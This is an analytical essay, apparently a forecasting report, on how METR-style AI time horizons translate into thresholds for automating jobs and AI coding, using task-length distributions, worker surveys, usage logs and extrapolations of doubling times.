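Both integrals run over all lengths from zero upward, and the denominator is the average length of a task. Suppose a job consists of nine one-hour tasks and one 91-hour task. An AI that can do only the one-hour tasks covers 90% of the tasks but 9% of the hours.

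To find a threshold, the forecaster picks a share, such as 99%, and raises *h* until the integral reaches it. The success curve has to describe the job in question. Nguyen and Fithian define the curve as an average over tasks of a given length from one particular distribution, so METR's curve applies to accounting only if accounting tasks are as hard for AI as METR's software tasks of the same length.

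### An invented job

In an invented example, a job's task lengths are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The median task takes two hours, and the standard deviation is three doublings, so about two thirds of tasks take between 15 minutes and 16 hours. As a first assumption, an AI completes every task shorter than its horizon and none that are longer.

Sixteen hours is three doublings, or one standard deviation, above the median task length of two hours, so an AI with a 16-hour horizon covers 84% of tasks. But it covers only about 14% of working hours, because long tasks take up most of the time. Weighting a lognormal distribution by length shifts it up by *σ*² ln 2 doublings without changing its shape, where *σ* is the standard deviation in doublings. With *σ* = 3, the shift is 6.2 doublings, a factor of about 75, so half of all working hours go to tasks longer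 than about 150 hours.

Covering 99% of tasks requires a horizon of about 250 hours, and covering 99% of the hours spent on them requires about 19,000. At the November 2026 pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would reach the second threshold almost two years after the first. By coincidence, these figures are close to the thresholds that Jurkovic and Lifland chose for a superhuman coder, 250 and 20,000 hours. Two forecasters picturing the same job could disagree by that much if one considered the share of tasks covered and the other the share of hours.

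Hours are a better measure than task counts for most milestones in this field, because they determine how much labor an AI replaces. An AI that covers 99% of the tasks in the invented job covers only 60% of the hours. If people still have to do the other 40%, the work goes about 2.5 times as fast, whereas putting 99% into the formula 1/(1 − *f*) would give a factor of 100.

The spread of lengths matters more than the median. Doubling the median doubles every threshold, so each is reached one doubling later. Raising the standard deviation from two doublings to three increases the ratio between the hour and task thresholds from about 7 to about 75. Forecasters therefore need good data on a job's longest tasks, which are rare and hard to time.

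### When success falls gradually

Real AIs fail some short tasks and complete some long ones. Replacing the sharp cutoff with METR's logistic curve (*β* = 1) lowers the share of tasks covered by an AI with a 16-hour horizon from 84% to 78%, but raises the share of hours from 14% to 20%. The extra hours come from occasional successes on very long tasks. A company might get little from these successes, because if an AI completes a month-long project only one time in ten, someone still has to check which attempt succeeded.

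| Share covered | Tasks, sharp cutoff | Hours, sharp cutoff | Tasks, logistic | Hours, logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours | 150 hours | 2 hours | 150 hours |
| 90% | 29 hours | 2,200 hours | 66 hours | 5,000 hours |
| 99% | 250 hours | 19,000 hours | 1,400 hours | 104,000 hours |

The 50% thresholds stay the same because the failures on short tasks and the successes on long ones cancel out. A 99% threshold leaves almost no room for failures, so the AI needs a far longer horizon to become reliable on ordinary tasks. A shallower curve increases the horizon required to cover 99% of tasks further, to roughly 15,000 hours with *β* = 0.6. A threshold for near-complete automation therefore depends heavily on how often AI fails at easy work, and METR has too few tasks to measure this well.

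The share covered is also an upper limit on the labor saved. METR says that to turn horizons into a speedup, researchers would need to know how long people spend prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and doing parts themselves. It suggests getting this data from screen recordings or coding tool logs.

### Task databases

The usual source for what workers do in their jobs is O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that divides 1,016 occupations into 18,796 tasks. It records how often workers do each task but not how long it takes. Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating time spent on work tasks*, estimated these durations for 876 occupations. They distinguish a task, such as writing prose, from an instance of it, such as writing the third chapter of a novel. The time spent on a task each day is the number of instances per day multiplied by the length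 of one instance.

They took the task frequencies from O\*NET and had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judge which task in each pair within an occupation takes longer per instance. They used comparisons because, in early trials, the model's direct estimates of task lengths added up to more hours than people work. An optimization program then found lengths that fitted the ranking and filled a seven-hour day. For 64% of occupations, no lengths satisfied the whole ranking, so the researchers dropped part of it. As a check, 10 or 11 workers in each of five occupations ranked their own tasks. The calculated ranking's correlation with the workers' combined ranking was 0.50 to 0.66, about the same as a typical worker's.

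Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then compared the share of a job's tasks that AI could speed up with the share of working time those tasks take. For massage therapists, AI could help with 44% of tasks, such as keeping records, but these take only 16% of working time. For actuaries, the figures were 37% of tasks and 89% of time, because analyzing statistics and calculating premiums fill most of their day. Measuring by hours instead of tasks replaced 11 of the 25 occupations ranked most exposed to AI. Counting hours always lowers coverage in the invented job, where only length makes a task hard, but it can raise coverage in a real job when AI is good at the work that takes longest, as it does for actuaries.

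These estimates give one typical length per task, so they don't distinguish a ten-minute analysis from a ten-week one. They would understate the spread of task lengths that the integral depends on.

*Sequential coherence a bottleneck in automation*, a project from a hackathon on the economics of AI, comes closest to the full derivation. The team asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash how long a person would need for each O\*NET task that can be done remotely, excluding waiting time, and adjusted the prompt until the answers roughly matched 100 of their own estimates. About 80% of tasks took eight hours or less, and a handful took more than six months. The team combined these estimates with a horizon that doubled every seven months and projected that, if length were the only obstacle, AI could do more than 60% of the tasks by 2026 and nearly all by 2030.

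The projection gives every task description equal weight, regardless of how often workers do the task or how long it takes. The team then valued automating 80% of tasks in the five most remote-friendly groups of occupations at $3.72 trillion, assuming that 80% of tasks account for 80% of the value. They call this a simplification, and it could cause a large error. In the invented job, a horizon that covers 80% of tasks covers about 11% of hours. Some descriptions are also too vague to have a length. The model's estimates for doing research and publishing the findings ranged from 40 hours to a year.

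### Mertens and colleagues' survey of workers

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected task lengths and AI success rates across nearly the whole range of US occupations. They started with O\*NET tasks on which a language model might save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 wrote instances of each task, each about 150 words long and containing all the necessary information. Workers with at least six months' experience in the occupation confirmed that an instance was realistic, said how long it would take, and rated answers from five AIs without being told they came from AI. A rating of 7 out of 9 meant a manager would accept the answer without edits. The data cover 6,648 tasks, 12,078 instances, 41 AIs released between June 2023 and August 2025, and 60,845 ratings.

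The median instance took 2.75 hours and the average was 10.6. A tenth took half an hour or less, and another tenth took 25 hours or more. A lognormal curve through those two points has a standard deviation of about 2.2 doublings, with a median of 3.5 hours and an average of 11.3, both a little above the real figures. If an AI could do every task up to its horizon and none beyond it, a 16-hour horizon would cover about 84% of the tasks on this curve and 30% of the hours. Covering 99% of the tasks would require a horizon of roughly 120 hours, and covering 99% of the hours would require roughly 1,270. Mertens and colleagues collected at most two instances of each task, regardless of how often workers do it, so their sample doesn't represent a typical working week.

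The AIs produced acceptable answers 60% of the time, answers as good as an average worker's 50% of the time, and better ones 27% of the time. Their success depended little on task length. When the time a task takes a human rose tenfold, the log-odds of success fell by 0.27, or about 6.6 percentage points from a starting rate of 60%. When Mertens and colleagues fitted METR's data in the same way, the log-odds fell by 1.08, four times as much. The curves that METR fits to individual AIs are even steeper, since a fivefold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons implies a drop of about 2 for each tenfold increase in length.

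A time horizon is almost meaningless when the curve is this flat. Taken literally, the fitted formula gives the AIs a 50% horizon of about 100 hours and an 80% horizon of under three seconds. The flat curve also means that weighting by hours instead of tasks would lower the success rate only from 60% to about 53%. For work like this, a forecaster would do better to extrapolate the success rate itself, which Mertens and colleagues also prefer. They found that the feasible task length doubled every 2.7 months, but they warn that a flat curve produces short doubling times even when AI improves little. The success rate of the best AIs rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year. If that trend continued, it would reach between 88% and 97% on most of these tasks by 2030, though the data include none of the AIs released in 2026.

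Mertens and colleagues model why the slope might differ between kinds of work. They assume that a task of length *T* requires a number of dependent steps proportional to *T*^*γ*, and that an AI fails at its first serious mistake. If the logarithm of the number of steps an AI can manage follows a logistic distribution with spread *σ*, the success curve is logistic with slope −*γ*/*σ*. When the number of dependent steps grows quickly with task length, *γ* is large and the curve is steep. In the survey, the slope was −0.34 for architecture and engineering jobs and −0.29 for computer and mathematical jobs. In about half of the 22 job families, it was too close to zero to detect.

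They also tested whether their methods produced the slope. Errors in the workers' time estimates would flatten the curve, but the typical error would have to be a factor of 5.5 to explain the whole difference from METR. Removing METR's shortest tasks barely changed METR's slope. The design of the instances is harder to rule out as a cause, because every prompt supplied the information needed and the AIs had to answer in 700 words or fewer. If a job takes a person 25 hours mainly because they have to gather facts and talk to colleagues, a prompt that supplies the results removes most of what made the job long. The flat curve may therefore reflect how well AIs write up long tasks more than how well they do the whole task.

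Newer AIs had almost the same slope (−0.28) as older ones (−0.27) and did better at every task length. This supports the integral whatever the slope, because if the pattern continues, a forecaster can shift the success curve to the right as AI improves without changing its shape.

### Logs of AI use and time records

AI companies can see which tasks people bring to AI. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) used Claude to estimate how long the work in 100,000 conversations would have taken a person, and the average was 1.4 hours. Anthropic checked such estimates against 1,000 software tasks with recorded times. Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the real times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates, although Claude saw only a title and a description. But Claude guessed too high on short tasks and too low on long ones.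 This error narrows the apparent spread of task lengths, which can greatly lower the highest thresholds without changing the median. In the invented job, narrowing the spread from 3 doublings to 2.5 would cut the threshold for 99% of hours from 19,000 to about 2,300.

Logs can also supply a success curve. Anthropic (2026) had Claude judge whether it had succeeded in conversations from November 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports success rates of about 60% on tasks of less than an hour and 45% on tasks of more than five hours for requests sent by other companies' software. Success fell to 50% at 3.5 hours for those requests and at about 19 hours in the chat app, compared with about two hours for the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on METR's tasks. Chat users can correct the AI as it works and hand over a long task in parts, so the 19-hour figure measures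 a person and an AI working together. People also tend to bring tasks they expect the AI to manage. Logs therefore probably overstate *p* for the job as a whole and miss the part of *f* that nobody hands over.

Some software teams record how long their tasks take, although these records don't cover AI companies. *The CESAW dataset* (Jones and Nichols, 2021) analyzes 61,817 tasks from 45 projects, with start and end times and interruptions. *A conversation around the analysis of the SiP effort estimation dataset* (2019) reports that 51% of tasks in another set of software records began and ended on the same day. The rest had a long tail, in which the number of tasks was roughly inversely proportional to the number of working days from start to finish. On that pattern, ten-day tasks are a tenth as common as one-day tasks and take up the same number of days in total. But these are elapsed days,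 and some tasks that needed little effort stayed open for a long time, so treating elapsed days as human time would make the threshold too high.

### Where a task begins and ends

The integral assumes a fixed list of tasks, but companies decide how to divide work into tasks, and AI changes which divisions are worthwhile. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes a data scientist who defines a question, finds data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. A company could give AI the middle three steps and have a person check only the report. Suppose each of the three takes two hours. With the logistic curve above, an AI with a 16-hour horizon would complete each one 89% of the time and the six-hour combination 73% of the time. The company might still prefer the combination, because it saves two rounds of checking.

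Demirer and colleagues found signs of this in data on how people use Claude. AI was more likely to do a step if it also did the neighboring ones. It did fewer of the steps that suited it when they were scattered through a process than when they were next to each other. Two jobs with identical task lengths can therefore be automated to different degrees, and the integral cannot capture that difference.

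The best reply is to calculate the threshold at more than one level. Jones and Nichols' records make this possible because they place each task within the hierarchy of its project. An average project has nearly 1,400 of the smallest tasks. Thresholds for the smallest tasks and for whole projects would give a lower and an upper bound. A milestone such as AC belongs nearer the upper bound, because it leaves no human coders to assemble the pieces.

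The gap between the bounds depends on whether long projects can be split. In the invented job with a sharp cutoff, 86% of working hours are in tasks too long for an AI with a 16-hour horizon. If people could split half of those hours into independent pieces of 16 hours or less, the AI's coverage would rise from 14% to 57%. A forecaster can follow METR in counting only work that has to happen in sequence, but must then add planning the split and combining the results to the distribution as separate tasks. None of the duration data described here record how much of a long task is sequential, and METR notes that most months-long tasks involve collaboration.

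### Insiders' hours and outsiders' hours

A company's time records show how long tasks take people who know its code, products and customers. The people METR times have much less context, and in METR's small comparison such outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. A two-hour task in the company's records could therefore be a 10- to 36-hour task on METR's scale.

A forecaster can correct for this by multiplying the derived threshold by the same factor. In the invented job, the sharp-cutoff threshold for 99% of tasks would rise from 250 hours to between 1,250 and 4,500, or by 2.3 to 4.2 doublings. The factor comes from a handful of tasks and, as Lifland argued, may shrink for long projects. A cleaner solution is to run AIs on a sample of the company's own tasks, with access to its documents and past discussions, and fit the success curve to the insiders' times. Both curves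 would then use insiders' hours, and the result would also account for anything that makes the company's tasks harder or easier than METR's.

Part of a job may have no usable success curve. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* cites an estimate that only about 35% of tasks in the US economy can be done remotely. If a job includes physical work, the forecaster has to set *p* to zero for that work or use a separate curve, and no horizon on software tasks will bring the total to 99%. This matters less for AC than for milestones that cover the whole economy.

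### Jobs that change along the way

Once AI takes over some tasks, people spend their time on others. If an AI removed every task of up to 16 hours from the invented job, the median task length would rise from 2 hours to about 38. A forecaster who measured the job again would get a higher threshold, even though the original work had not become harder. The remaining work can also differ in kind. Anthropic estimates that without the tasks Claude already performs, travel agents would be left with more routine work, such as selling tickets and collecting payments, while property managers would lose bookkeeping and keep contract negotiations.

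Forecasters can fix the list of tasks at a date, for example by defining the milestone as 99% of the hours that a company's programmers worked in 2026. This keeps the threshold constant and makes the forecast checkable, but AI could reach the threshold while the company still employs as many people as before, working on tasks that were not on the list. Alternatively, forecasters can measure the tasks again every year. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' method makes this cheap, since ranking the tasks of all 876 occupations cost $250, though O\*NET has to list the new tasks first. For AC, an updated list fits the definition better, because the company's engineers would have to be dispensable in the work they are doing at that time.

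## Extending the scale beyond the longest measured tasks

Forecasters usually arrive at a threshold far longer than METR can measure, whether they guess it or calculate it from a job's tasks. In May 2026, METR warned on its results page that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with Time Horizon 1.1, the set of 228 tasks it was then using. Its November 2026 update used longer tasks and put the best AIs at about 40 hours, or one work week. The table shows the number of doublings from 16 hours and from 40 hours to four of the thresholds discussed earlier.

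| Threshold | Hours | Doublings from 16 hours | Doublings from 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-month AI | 167 | 3.4 | 2.1 |
| AC, Kokotajlo, April 2026 | 2,000 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| SC, Lifland, April 2025 | 20,000 | 10.3 | 9.0 |
| AC, Lifland, April 2026 | 250,000 | 13.9 | 12.6 |

All but the first of these thresholds require 80% reliability, at which AIs' horizons are much shorter. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), a study of whether companies will start writing their own software, reports that the longest 50% horizon METR published for the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks was 17.4 hours, and that the same AI had an 80% horizon of only 3.1 hours. Getting from 3.1 hours to 2,000 would take more than nine doublings. The 50% horizon doubled only about eight times between GPT-4, at 4 minutes, and the AI at 17.4 hours.

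### Why long horizons are hard to measure

The longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 take people about 30 hours, but METR's formula can produce a longer horizon. If an AI succeeds at most of the longest tasks, its success curve falls to 50% beyond the data, at a task length that depends on the curve's assumed shape.

Suppose the longest tasks in a set are ten 16-hour tasks, and an AI completes eight of them. On METR's logistic curve, an 80% success rate at 16 hours implies a 50% horizon of 64 hours if the slope *β* is 1, and 161 hours if it is 0.6. If the AI completes nine, the horizons become 144 and 623 hours. METR fits all the tasks together, so one more success would move a real estimate less. But the slope then comes largely from shorter tasks, and the forecaster has to assume that success keeps falling at the same rate on longer tasks that nobody has tried.

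If an AI completed every task, the data would set no upper limit on its horizon. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* deals with a similar problem on a different measure, the length of task a model can do without first writing out its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks. To get a rough estimate, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that the model would fail all of them. That assumption may be reasonable for a model that has to answer immediately. On METR's scale, it would presuppose the result, because METR is trying to find the task lengths at which AIs start to fail.

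By early 2026 the best AIs could reliably do all but about a dozen of METR's tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in March that it had become "really hard to discriminate between different capability levels" in this range. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that month and could say only that its 50% horizon was at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. The ends of that interval are 2.7 doublings apart, or about ten months of progress at the November 2026 pace.

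With so few informative tasks, small decisions about the analysis matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in regularization, a part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme values. Correcting it lowered the 50% horizons of recent AIs by up to 20% and had less effect on older AIs. *How to game the METR plot* points out that an earlier version of the task set had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the AIs of the time, so one or two extra successes raised a horizon noticeably. A company could gain those successes by training its AI on similar machine-learning and cybersecurity problems.

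Adding long tasks reduces uncertainty at the upper end of the estimates. When METR moved to Time Horizon 1.1, the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, and the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But less than four months later, METR had to add the 16-hour notice.

### What longer tasks cost

Having two people attempt each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. At the same hourly rate, fifty one-month tasks would take 16,700 hours and more than five million dollars, and fifty one-year tasks would take 200,000 hours and more than sixty million dollars. METR would need still more attempts if it kept averaging only the successful ones, since some people would fail or give up.

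Time is a bigger obstacle than money for the longest tasks. A person working alone needs a year to finish a one-year task, and at a doubling time of 3.6 months, AI's horizon grows tenfold in a year. Even if METR could pay for the tasks, AIs might be close to mastering them by the time it had the human results. Measurement also lags behind AI progress on shorter tasks, though less severely. Malo and colleagues note that the Time Horizon 1.1 series ends with AIs released in April 2026, so forecasters had no comparable horizons for the many models released over the next several months.

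Estimating task lengths is much cheaper than timing people, and METR already relies on estimates for most of its longest tasks. Researchers could also train AI judges to estimate task lengths and check their estimates against the times people took on tasks they completed. Either way, errors become harder to detect as tasks get longer, because there are fewer human times to compare with the estimates.

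### METR's November 2026 update

METR's update of 20 November 2026 was its first attempt to measure AIs well above the 16-hour limit. It included tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set, and the exponential trend continued on them. Faisal reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months, compared with 4.3 months for AIs released since 2023 on the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks. At the faster rate, going from a 40-hour horizon to a 2,000-hour one would take about 20 months instead of about 24.

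Part of that difference may come from the change of tasks, as it probably did in METR's January revision. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge the problem in the title of the November update, which describes capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure".

The estimated task lengths are another source of error. In a reanalysis, ErnestScribbler calculated that if METR's human times were all wrong in the same direction by as much as people's times typically differ from each other, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3. That is 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months of progress at the November pace, but the doubling time would stay the same.

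An error that grows with task length would be worse for a forecast. If METR's experts judged short tasks correctly but thought long ones took twice as long as they do, a 40-hour horizon would really be 20 hours, and the horizon would have grown more slowly than the chart shows. The error could also go the other way. ErnestScribbler suspects METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would make those tasks look too short and AI's progress look too slow. Testing this requires data on who attempted which tasks, which ErnestScribbler has requested from METR.

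Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots alongside horizons, especially when a task set grows to include longer tasks, because the time a task takes humans is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. The plots can show whether going from 30-hour tasks to the new 100-hour ones adds as much difficulty for AIs as the trend assumes.

The update also included tasks that depend on judgment and matter for automating AI research. In one, METR asked AIs to design new tests of AI ability, and its researchers scored the results and found none useful, according to Newsroom America, citing an article in MIT Technology Review. In another, AIs graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results, but said researchers need to do much more work to understand them fully.

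Designing a useful test is part of an AI researcher's job, so these failures bear more on SAR than on AC. But they don't give SAR a threshold, because if every AI scores zero, the results show neither a trend nor how far the best AI is from its first success.

### Dates for a work week, month and year

In October 2026, before the update, Malo and colleagues extended METR's trend to horizons of a work day, week, month and year. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the best AIs' horizons, once for AIs since 2023 and once for AIs since 2019. Like METR, they left out AIs with 50% horizons above 16 hours. In the fit since 2023, horizons doubled every 129 days (95% interval 102 to 154 days).

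AIs had already passed the 8-hour work day at 50% reliability. The faster trend reaches the 40-hour work week around December 2026, and the slower one in November 2027. The table shows the dates for longer tasks.

| Trend | Work month, 50% | Work month, 80% | Work year, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIs since 2023 | September 2027 | September 2028 | January 2030 |
| AIs since 2019 | November 2028 | August 2030 | August 2032 |

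A work year at 50% reliability is 3.6 doublings beyond a work month. The faster trend would reach it around the end of 2028, and the slower trend in the second half of 2030.

For the work month at 50% reliability, the faster trend gives a range of April 2027 to February 2028. Malo and colleagues drew 10,000 random samples of the AIs, fitted the line to each, and took the middle 90% of the dates. The range shows how much the date depends on which AIs are in the data. As they say, it does not include the uncertainty from METR's choice of tasks. It also leaves out uncertainty about whether 2023 is the right starting year, and the slower trend's date is nine months after the range ends.

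A forecaster using these dates for AC has to choose a column as well as a row. Kokotajlo's April 2026 threshold for AC, a work year at 80% reliability, gives a date between January 2030 and August 2032. His median in August 2026 was November 2027, far earlier than a constant doubling time on METR's older tasks would give. Accelerating growth can account for a difference this large.

Malo and colleagues present their dates as an extrapolation of a benchmark trend, not as predictions of when companies will stop buying software. The distinction matters because, as they point out, software has to keep working after its release. An AI that could complete a one-month programming task might still produce a program that was hard to maintain. They examine Craft, a set of 12 applications meant to replace commercial products such as Photoshop and Word. It grew to 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days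 of public development, mostly with the help of AI. In the project's own plans, the applications had a median rating of 50% ready for real work.

### What past extrapolations got right

The best argument for extrapolating is that the trend has held for a long time. At METR's original doubling time of about seven months, the horizon doubled around 11 times between early 2019 and early 2025, growing more than a thousandfold. Tasks that take a person seconds probably require quite different skills from debugging that takes an hour, but the horizon kept growing at a similar pace. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data from those years much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a fixed date.

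METR's page also explains why a good fit cannot rule out a future slowdown. Growth that eventually levels off can look exponential at first, and small changes in the early data lead to very different estimates of where it will level off. METR had seen no sign of a slowdown, but forecasters might not detect one until it had begun.

To test how well the older trend would have predicted later results, Malo and colleagues fitted it only to the best AIs released before February 2025, when the first widely used coding agents appeared. They then compared it with the eight leading AIs METR measured afterward. All eight had longer 50% horizons than the trend predicted, by a median factor of 3.6. That is almost two doublings, or about eight months of progress at the pace since 2023.

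Cotra had to revise her January 2026 forecast within weeks. The long-run trend, she noted, implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She set her median higher, at 24 hours, to allow for faster recent growth, and her 80th percentile at about 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours in February, and she concluded that she had been much too conservative. METR's November figure for GPT-6 Astra was at about the 80th percentile of her January forecast, with more than a month of the year left.

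The faster trend has done better so far. It reaches a horizon of one work week in December 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, has a horizon of about that length. The forecast was about three months late, which is less than one doubling time. Astra's horizon was measured on METR's new tasks, but the forecast was based on its old ones, so some of the agreement could be luck.

Conversions from other scales have also overestimated time horizons. The line fitted to Anthropic's internal version of ECI predicted that Claude Mythos Preview would have horizons of 40.3 hours at 50% reliability and 5.5 hours at 80%. METR estimated 17.4 and 3.1 hours for an early version of the model. The 80% figure is the better test, and the prediction for it was 1.8 times METR's estimate. The finished model may have been better than the version METR tested, which would explain some of the difference.

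All of these tests cover one or two years and a few doublings. They support extending the recent trend to one-month AI, which is only two doublings above the November horizons. They provide much weaker support for extending it to 2,000 hours, and almost none for extending it to Lifland's 250,000. The past errors also show that the pace can change within a year or two, and forecasts for AC that assume a constant doubling time extend much further than that.

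### Whether month-long work is different

Months-long projects require skills that hardly matter in an hour-long task, such as noticing that a plan is failing, deciding what to drop, and working for weeks before learning whether an early decision was right. AI companies rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards an AI for successful attempts and is harder to use when success is hard to define or slow to confirm. Choosing a research direction has both problems. If longer projects involve more decisions like this, the horizon on real projects could grow more slowly once AI has mastered week-long work.

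Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* offers some support for this concern. It found faster progress on three of the measures it examined, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI cautions that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. WeirdML V2, which tests AIs without external tools, showed no similar acceleration, but Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier data on it and could easily have missed a change.

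On the other hand, many month-long projects consist of shorter tasks. Teams of people divide up the work and track it in documents and lists, and AI agents can do the same. This suggests that a company could automate a one-month project with AIs whose horizons are shorter than a month. It is no reason to expect a one-month horizon sooner, because METR's horizon covers only work that cannot be split up easily. A forecaster who finds the argument convincing should lower the horizon they require for automation and keep the same growth curve.

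METR's main measure needs tasks that a computer can score, so METR could find a smooth trend up to one-month tasks even if real month-long work does not follow that trend. A milestone such as SAR also involves long projects without checkable results.

Evidence from inside AI companies suggests that the gap between test tasks and real work is already large for short tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80% horizons from real work at OpenAI and Google with horizons estimated from ECI scores. For the same models, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best AIs on 1 September 2026, the estimate was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes.

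The 133-fold gap depends heavily on how Naam extended METR's scale. METR's last published 80% horizon was 3.1 hours, for an AI released in April. If that horizon had doubled every 3.6 months since, it would have reached about 8 hours by September, 40 times OpenAI's figure. The conversion from ECI therefore accounts for a factor of about three in the gap.

A 40-fold gap is still more than five doublings, or about 19 months of progress. If the gap stayed constant, forecasters could multiply their thresholds by 40. Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. If so, no fixed threshold on METR's scale would give the right date.

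Some real requests are also impossible for anyone to complete, an objection that Naam addresses in a reply to critics. Such requests lower an 80% horizon a great deal. If one request in ten is impossible, an AI has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. A few months of data from two companies are also too little to establish a trend, but this kind of evidence could show whether METR's scale still means the same thing as horizons grow.

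### Judging research ability without a horizon

When an AI is too capable for METR to measure its horizon well, METR can still look directly at how it does research. Before the release of Claude Mythos Preview, METR gave an early version of the model an unpublished machine-learning problem. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights behind the known solution, while Claude Opus 4.6 found two, according to *METR*, a web page that summarizes the assessment. An experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to come up with, test and implement the insights Mythos Preview found.

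METR also saw that the AI judged the quality of ideas poorly, did too little to test its hypotheses and drew overconfident conclusions. A horizon would have combined these weaknesses with the AI's successes in one number. The list of weaknesses is more informative for SAR, which depends on research taste, but results on a single problem cannot show how quickly the weaknesses are disappearing.

Anthropic also surveyed 16 of its researchers on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher who works remotely, and they said it could not. A survey like this covers something close to a milestone and needs no conversion from hours. But the respondents work for the company whose model they are judging, and a series of "no" answers gives little evidence about when the first "yes" will come.

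METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used confidential evidence from Anthropic to study how much AI was speeding up research there. Newsroom America summarizes the finding as a possible doubling of the pace of AI progress at the company. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other AI developers. METR said that much of this evidence could be read in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

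Forecasters could use a direct assessment like this to check a threshold. If AI with a horizon of about a week really doubles the pace of research at a leading company, a model that predicts almost no speedup at that horizon needs changing. But one assessment gives only one data point, and outsiders cannot examine most of what it is based on. METR would have to repeat it several times, using comparable methods, before forecasters could extend a trend as they do with time horizons.

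## Whether time horizons become infinite in finite time

The AI Futures Project's dates for AC are early partly because it expects each doubling of the time horizon to take less progress than the one before. If each doubling takes a fixed percentage less than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into a limited period, and the horizon becomes infinite on a definite date.

### What an infinite horizon would mean

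Tasks that nobody can do have no human completion time, so they are not on METR's scale. The AI Futures Project expects that AI will eventually be better than people at coding tasks of every length. A company would then never be better off hiring a person, however long the task, so the project concludes that the horizon must go to infinity.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that even a godlike superintelligence would be a finite system, so its time horizon might grow from 10 years to 10,000 but would never become infinite. The project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* traces this kind of disagreement to two meanings of task length. If length means intrinsic difficulty, such as the number of steps, some tasks will be too hard for any given AI, and its horizon will be finite. But if length means the time people take, an AI has an infinite horizon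 once it can complete every task that people can.

Even so, an AI could outperform people at every task length and still have a finite horizon on METR's scale, because the scale uses a fixed success rate. If people complete 30% of year-long tasks and an AI completes 40%, the AI's 50% horizon is still probably less than a year. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, quotes a passage in which the *AI 2027* forecasters acknowledged this problem.

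Lifland has since argued that an AI with better planning skills than people would probably have an infinite 80% horizon anyway. Its success rate might rise with task length, or fall but level off above 80%. He thinks each of these outcomes is more likely than a fall below 80%. He imagines human coders sped up 100 times. If they have a 2% chance of completing a task in one attempt, can make 100 independent attempts in the time allowed, and can recognize a success, they would succeed 87% of the time.

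This works only if the chance per attempt stays above about 1.6% however long the task is. The curve METR fitted to its contractors' results has no such floor. With the slope given in *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, the fitted success rate falls to 1.6% at about 3,000 hours, so that would be the sped-up coders' 80% horizon. The contractors had reasons to give up early, so the true figure could be much higher. Whether it is infinite depends on how people do on tasks far longer than any METR has given them.

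None of the thresholds that forecasters have used for AC requires an infinite horizon. A company has no infinitely long programming tasks, and it could replace its programmers once AI could handle the longest project that it cannot split up. Infinite horizons affect the date of AC mainly because a horizon that becomes infinite in finite time reaches a one-year or 100-year threshold sooner than one that keeps doubling at a constant pace.

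### How the doublings add up

Let *t*₁ be the time the first doubling takes and *d* the ratio of each doubling's length to the previous one's. The time for *n* doublings is

*t*₁ + *t*₁*d* + *t*₁*d*² + … + *t*₁*d*^(*n*−1) = *t*₁(1 − *d*^*n*) / (1 − *d*)

If *d* is less than 1, *d*^*n* shrinks toward zero as *n* grows, and the total time approaches *t*₁/(1 − *d*). In the superexponential version of the *AI 2027* forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic set the first doubling at 4.5 months and made each later one 10% shorter than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take 4.5/0.1 = 45 months.

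The 15-minute starting horizon must double 16.3 times to reach Lifland's threshold of 20,000 hours. If each doubling takes 4.5 months, this takes 73 months, so a horizon starting in March 2025 would reach the threshold in April 2031. If doubling times shrink, it would reach the threshold after about 37 months, in April 2028, and become infinite eight months later, in December 2028.

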